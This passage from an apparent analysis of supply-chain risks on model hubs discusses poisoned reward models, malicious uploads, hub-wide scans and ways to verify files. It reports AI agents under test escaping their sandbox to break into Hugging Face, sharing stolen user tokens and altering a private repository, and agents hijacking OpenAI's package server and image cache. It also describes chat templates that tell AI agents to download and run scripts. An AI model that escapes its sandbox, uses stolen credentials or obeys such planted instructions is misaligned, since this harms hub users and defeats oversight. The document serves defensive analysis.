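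Preference datasets and model weights stored in a format that can't run code, such as safetensors for weights, can't read the team's passwords or upload themselves to another account, so they can't spread like Shai-Hulud. But the packages that load these files can do both. The LiteLLM malware collected credentials from the machines it infected, and on a training machine those might include a token for uploading models to a hub.

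Compromised packages and poisoned reward models differ most in what it takes to remove them. After the LiteLLM attack, a victim could delete the bad version, install a clean one and replace every credential the malware might have read. Cleaning an infected machine thoroughly can take a lot of work, but engineers can read the malicious code to learn what it could do. Deleting a poisoned reward model leaves its effects in every model trained against it, mixed in with everything else those models learned. If the team then uses one of those models to write training data for the next, the behavior could pass into a model that never used the bad reward model. A lock file wouldn't list that connection, so the team would find it only if it had recorded which model produced which data.

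## What attacks on model hubs show

Most attackers who compromised packages wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or access to other machines. Model hubs also hold preference data and weights, which an attacker could alter to change how other people's models behave. In July 2026, intruders at Hugging Face had an unusually good opportunity to do that.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The intruders were AI agents. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some of their safeguards for the test. The agents escaped the test environment and went to Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks. They broke in through flaws in how the hub's servers process uploaded datasets and were active there from July 11 to July 13.

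According to the technical report that OpenAI published on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 dataset-processing servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained production credentials, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Several of the permissions they gained would have let them change things:

- One agent found 14 users' access tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the hub, and shared the tokens with other agents.
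- Agents got administrator-level access to one cluster of servers, which OpenAI describes in one place as read-only. They also started a program with high privileges in another cluster.
- Agents changed a private code repository and proposed the change for merging. Nobody merged or released it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the hub). The company made a stronger claim about its own container images and software packages, saying it had verified that they were clean. It didn't explain what it had checked for the public files, so "no evidence" could mean anything from a full comparison to a quick look at the logs.

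*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarizes the technical timeline that Hugging Face released later in July, based on about 17,600 recovered actions. Hugging Face found no unauthorized code change, container image or package that had reached users, and no database writes from the machines it examined. Its controls blocked 84 operations on stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still read one object containing 136 keys. The summary calls these findings bounded because they cover only the records and machines that Hugging Face reviewed.

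The agents also had no apparent reason to alter anyone's data. They wanted benchmark answers, and the five customer datasets that Hugging Face identified had names and files suggesting a link to benchmarks. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and made destructive cloud requests only as dry runs, which test a command without carrying it out. An intruder who wanted to alter a reward model might have used the same access to do so.

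### How outsiders could check for tampering

People who recorded digests before July don't have to rely on Hugging Face's logs. An attacker who altered a dataset with a stolen token would have created a new commit, which the account's owner could recognize as someone else's. Altering the stored bytes directly would have left the commit unchanged, but a large file's SHA-256 digest would no longer match the one in its Git pointer.

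Hugging Face could compare all its large files with their pointers. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts the size of the hub's GGUF repositories at 2.56 petabytes. One machine hashing 2 GB per second would take 15 days to process that much data, and 100 such machines would take less than four hours. An intruder with enough control could also rewrite the pointers and commits, and then only commit hashes saved elsewhere would expose the change.

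A team with no earlier digest could check a publisher's signature instead, but few files on the hub have one.

Checking the hub today also can't reveal a temporary change. If an intruder had altered a file on July 11 and restored it on July 13, the only remaining evidence would be on the disks and in the caches of people who downloaded it in between. A team that fetched anything during those days should compare its copy with a digest from before the intrusion, or with a fresh download if it has none.

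The publisher's digest and signature don't cover the Parquet copies that Hugging Face makes of datasets, and the intruders controlled servers that process datasets. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents altered a Parquet copy, and the team in the running example could rule out such a change by comparing its copy's contents with the publisher's original file.

### Tokens left in public

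The agents got the 14 user tokens without breaking into Hugging Face, because the tokens were already public. Exposed tokens were an old problem. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that in 2023 the security company Lasso Security found exposed tokens that gave access to more than 600 accounts, including accounts of Google, Meta and Microsoft.

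Anyone who found a token with write permission could have replaced a model under its owner's name.

### Malicious uploads

Most of the known attacks involved no break-in or stolen token, because anyone can open an account on a hub and upload files.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. By May 7, an imitation was among the most popular repositories on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added malware that stole passwords from Windows machines. The repository showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. An earlier version of the report called that number "likely artificially inflated", so it doesn't reliably show how many people ran the malware,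 but it may have helped convince people that the repository was genuine.

A campaign that began in September imitated small test versions of Qwen2, a family of open models. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* that Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts. The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total. The most popular, with 28,412 downloads, contained no model, only a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's machine. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

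The Qwen2 imitations worked only if the user allowed the library to run Python code from the repository. Hugging Face's automatic scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, so they missed the imitations. After Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the first accounts, the attacker returned within days with 19 more repositories. When Pluto Security published its findings, a copy of the main repository was still available from another account.

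An AI agent ran another campaign in November. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the security company JFrog found that the agent had published a fake Llama model whose files stole credentials. The agent tested the malware on its own machine and exposed its own keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim.

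Some attackers use hubs only to attract visitors. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in December on pages that direct players of games such as Roblox to password-stealing malware.

As with the malicious packages, checking the hub's digests would not have stopped any of these uploads. Requiring a signature from OpenAI or from Qwen's developers would have exposed the imitations of their models, provided those companies signed the real ones.

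### A scan of 3.27 million repositories

On November 26, 2026, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. The title overstates the result because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün explains in the text.

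In two of the five models, the uploader had hidden a remote-control program in the GGUF file, after the weights, where the loading software doesn't read. A changed chat template made the model's output include a request to run a command that would start the program. In the other three, the template contained instructions for AI agents to download and run a script. Loading any of the models was harmless by itself.

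The scan examined chat templates and looked for extra data after the weights. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the number of templates as 572,184. The scanner read them without running any model, so it could cover the whole hub, but it could find only certain kinds of attack:

| Alteration | Could the scan find it? |
|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in a chat template | Yes, if they were there on the day of the scan |
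| A program hidden after the weights in a GGUF file | Yes |
| Malicious Python code in the repository, as in the Qwen2 imitations | It looked for other things |
| Weights that someone had edited or trained to contain a backdoor | No |
| Reversed labels in a preference dataset | No, because it covered only model repositories |
| A file that a mirror had altered | No, because it read the hub's copies |

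The two models with hidden programs had clean templates when they first appeared on November 22 and 24, and their uploader changed the templates on November 26. A scan of the templates alone would have found nothing wrong on November 25. A team that had pinned the first version of either model would have avoided the malicious template, but its copy of the model would still have contained the hidden program.

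Five in 3.27 million is therefore not the rate of malicious models on the hub. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, had examined more than four million models and found unsafe or suspicious issues in about 51,700 of them, or 1.3%. But that count covers anything suspicious, and a file that could run code when loaded isn't necessarily an attack. Some real malicious code also comes from people testing defenses. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* mentions that many flagged models seemed to come from a South Korean research network and may have been the work of security researchers.

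Digests can be used to identify known malicious files without downloading them. After the November scan, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, then found one of the files under a different name on Ollama, another service for distributing models. Cornelißen requested only Ollama's manifest and saw that the model's SHA-256 digest matched the one in Düzgün's report. Any team could search its own caches in the same way.

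Hugging Face's virus scanner checks only files smaller than 2 GB, as Cornelißen also points out. It would skip the 5 GB copy of the reward model in the running example.

### Why real attacks differ from laboratory ones

The laboratory attacks changed models' outputs or which answers they ranked higher. In the recorded uploads, attackers used models mainly to get malware onto someone's machine.

Money probably explains much of this. Pluto Security estimates that the main wallet in the Qwen2 campaign received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency, and the attacker didn't have to supply a working model. Someone who poisons a reward model has to make it score well enough that a team keeps using it, wait for the team to train with it, and then find a way to profit from the trained model's behavior. A competitor or a government might have a reason to do this, but a thief can make money sooner by stealing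 passwords.

The chat templates that Düzgün found are the closest match to earlier research. Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues later measured such attacks on 18 models. Düzgün's report came 16 months after Pillar's demonstration. Criminals may never adopt the attacks on preference data, but the absence of such attacks so far is weak evidence that they won't, because most of the relevant experiments are also recent.

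### Whether anyone has altered preference data on a mirror

None of the attacks above involved a confirmed change to a preference dataset or reward model on a mirror or cache. But these are only a few publicized cases, and most were found by security companies looking for malware. They don't rule out that someone has made such a change, or even that someone has documented one.

The nearest case was inside OpenAI's network, during the same tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI ran a server that cached software packages and container images, which are packaged environments for running a program. On July 9, an agent began an attack that put its own image into this cache under the name of a trusted one. Anyone who requested the trusted image could have received the agent's version, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone did.

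The agent was trying to get a machine in its evaluation to run the image so that the agent could complete its task. The same substitution would work for a reward model if the downloader requested the model by name and didn't check it against the publisher's digest.

OpenAI's account also shows that a mirror's operator can lose control of it without noticing. In an earlier incident, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's package server on June 26. An alert the next day led staff to some of the agents' activity, but the staff decided not to stop the evaluation. They discovered the takeover on July 5, after heavy traffic made the server unavailable. An intruder who only altered one dataset would not have caused an outage.

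Attacks on preference data are probably rare. They offer no quick payment, and the attacker can't be sure they will work. Anyone who controls a mirror could instead spread ordinary malware, which works on many more people than the few teams that train on downloaded preferences.

But hardly anyone could notice such an attack. Scanners look for dangerous code, not reversed labels. Most of the public projects that Hinds and Kammel examined don't pin what they download, so they probably have no earlier digest to compare with. If a trained model behaves oddly, its developers will probably suspect their own settings or ordinary label errors before they suspect the mirror.

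The number of public reports depends on how often people detect each kind of attack. If each malware campaign on a hub had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that five campaigns would all stay hidden would be only 3%. If each altered preference dataset had a 2% chance, 50 such attacks would all stay hidden 36% of the time. These rates are invented for illustration, but the true rate for preference data is surely much lower than the rate for malware.

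Tampering with preference data is probably much less common than malware, given the motives of the attackers seen so far. The lack of public cases is only weak further evidence of this, and it can't be used to estimate how often such tampering happens.

Researchers could inexpensively test whether mirrors serve altered files by downloading popular preference datasets and reward models through the main mirrors, from several networks, and comparing the files with digests obtained directly from the hub. If 3,000 randomly chosen downloads all matched, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of such downloads were altered. The test would still miss a mirror that sent altered files only to one chosen team.
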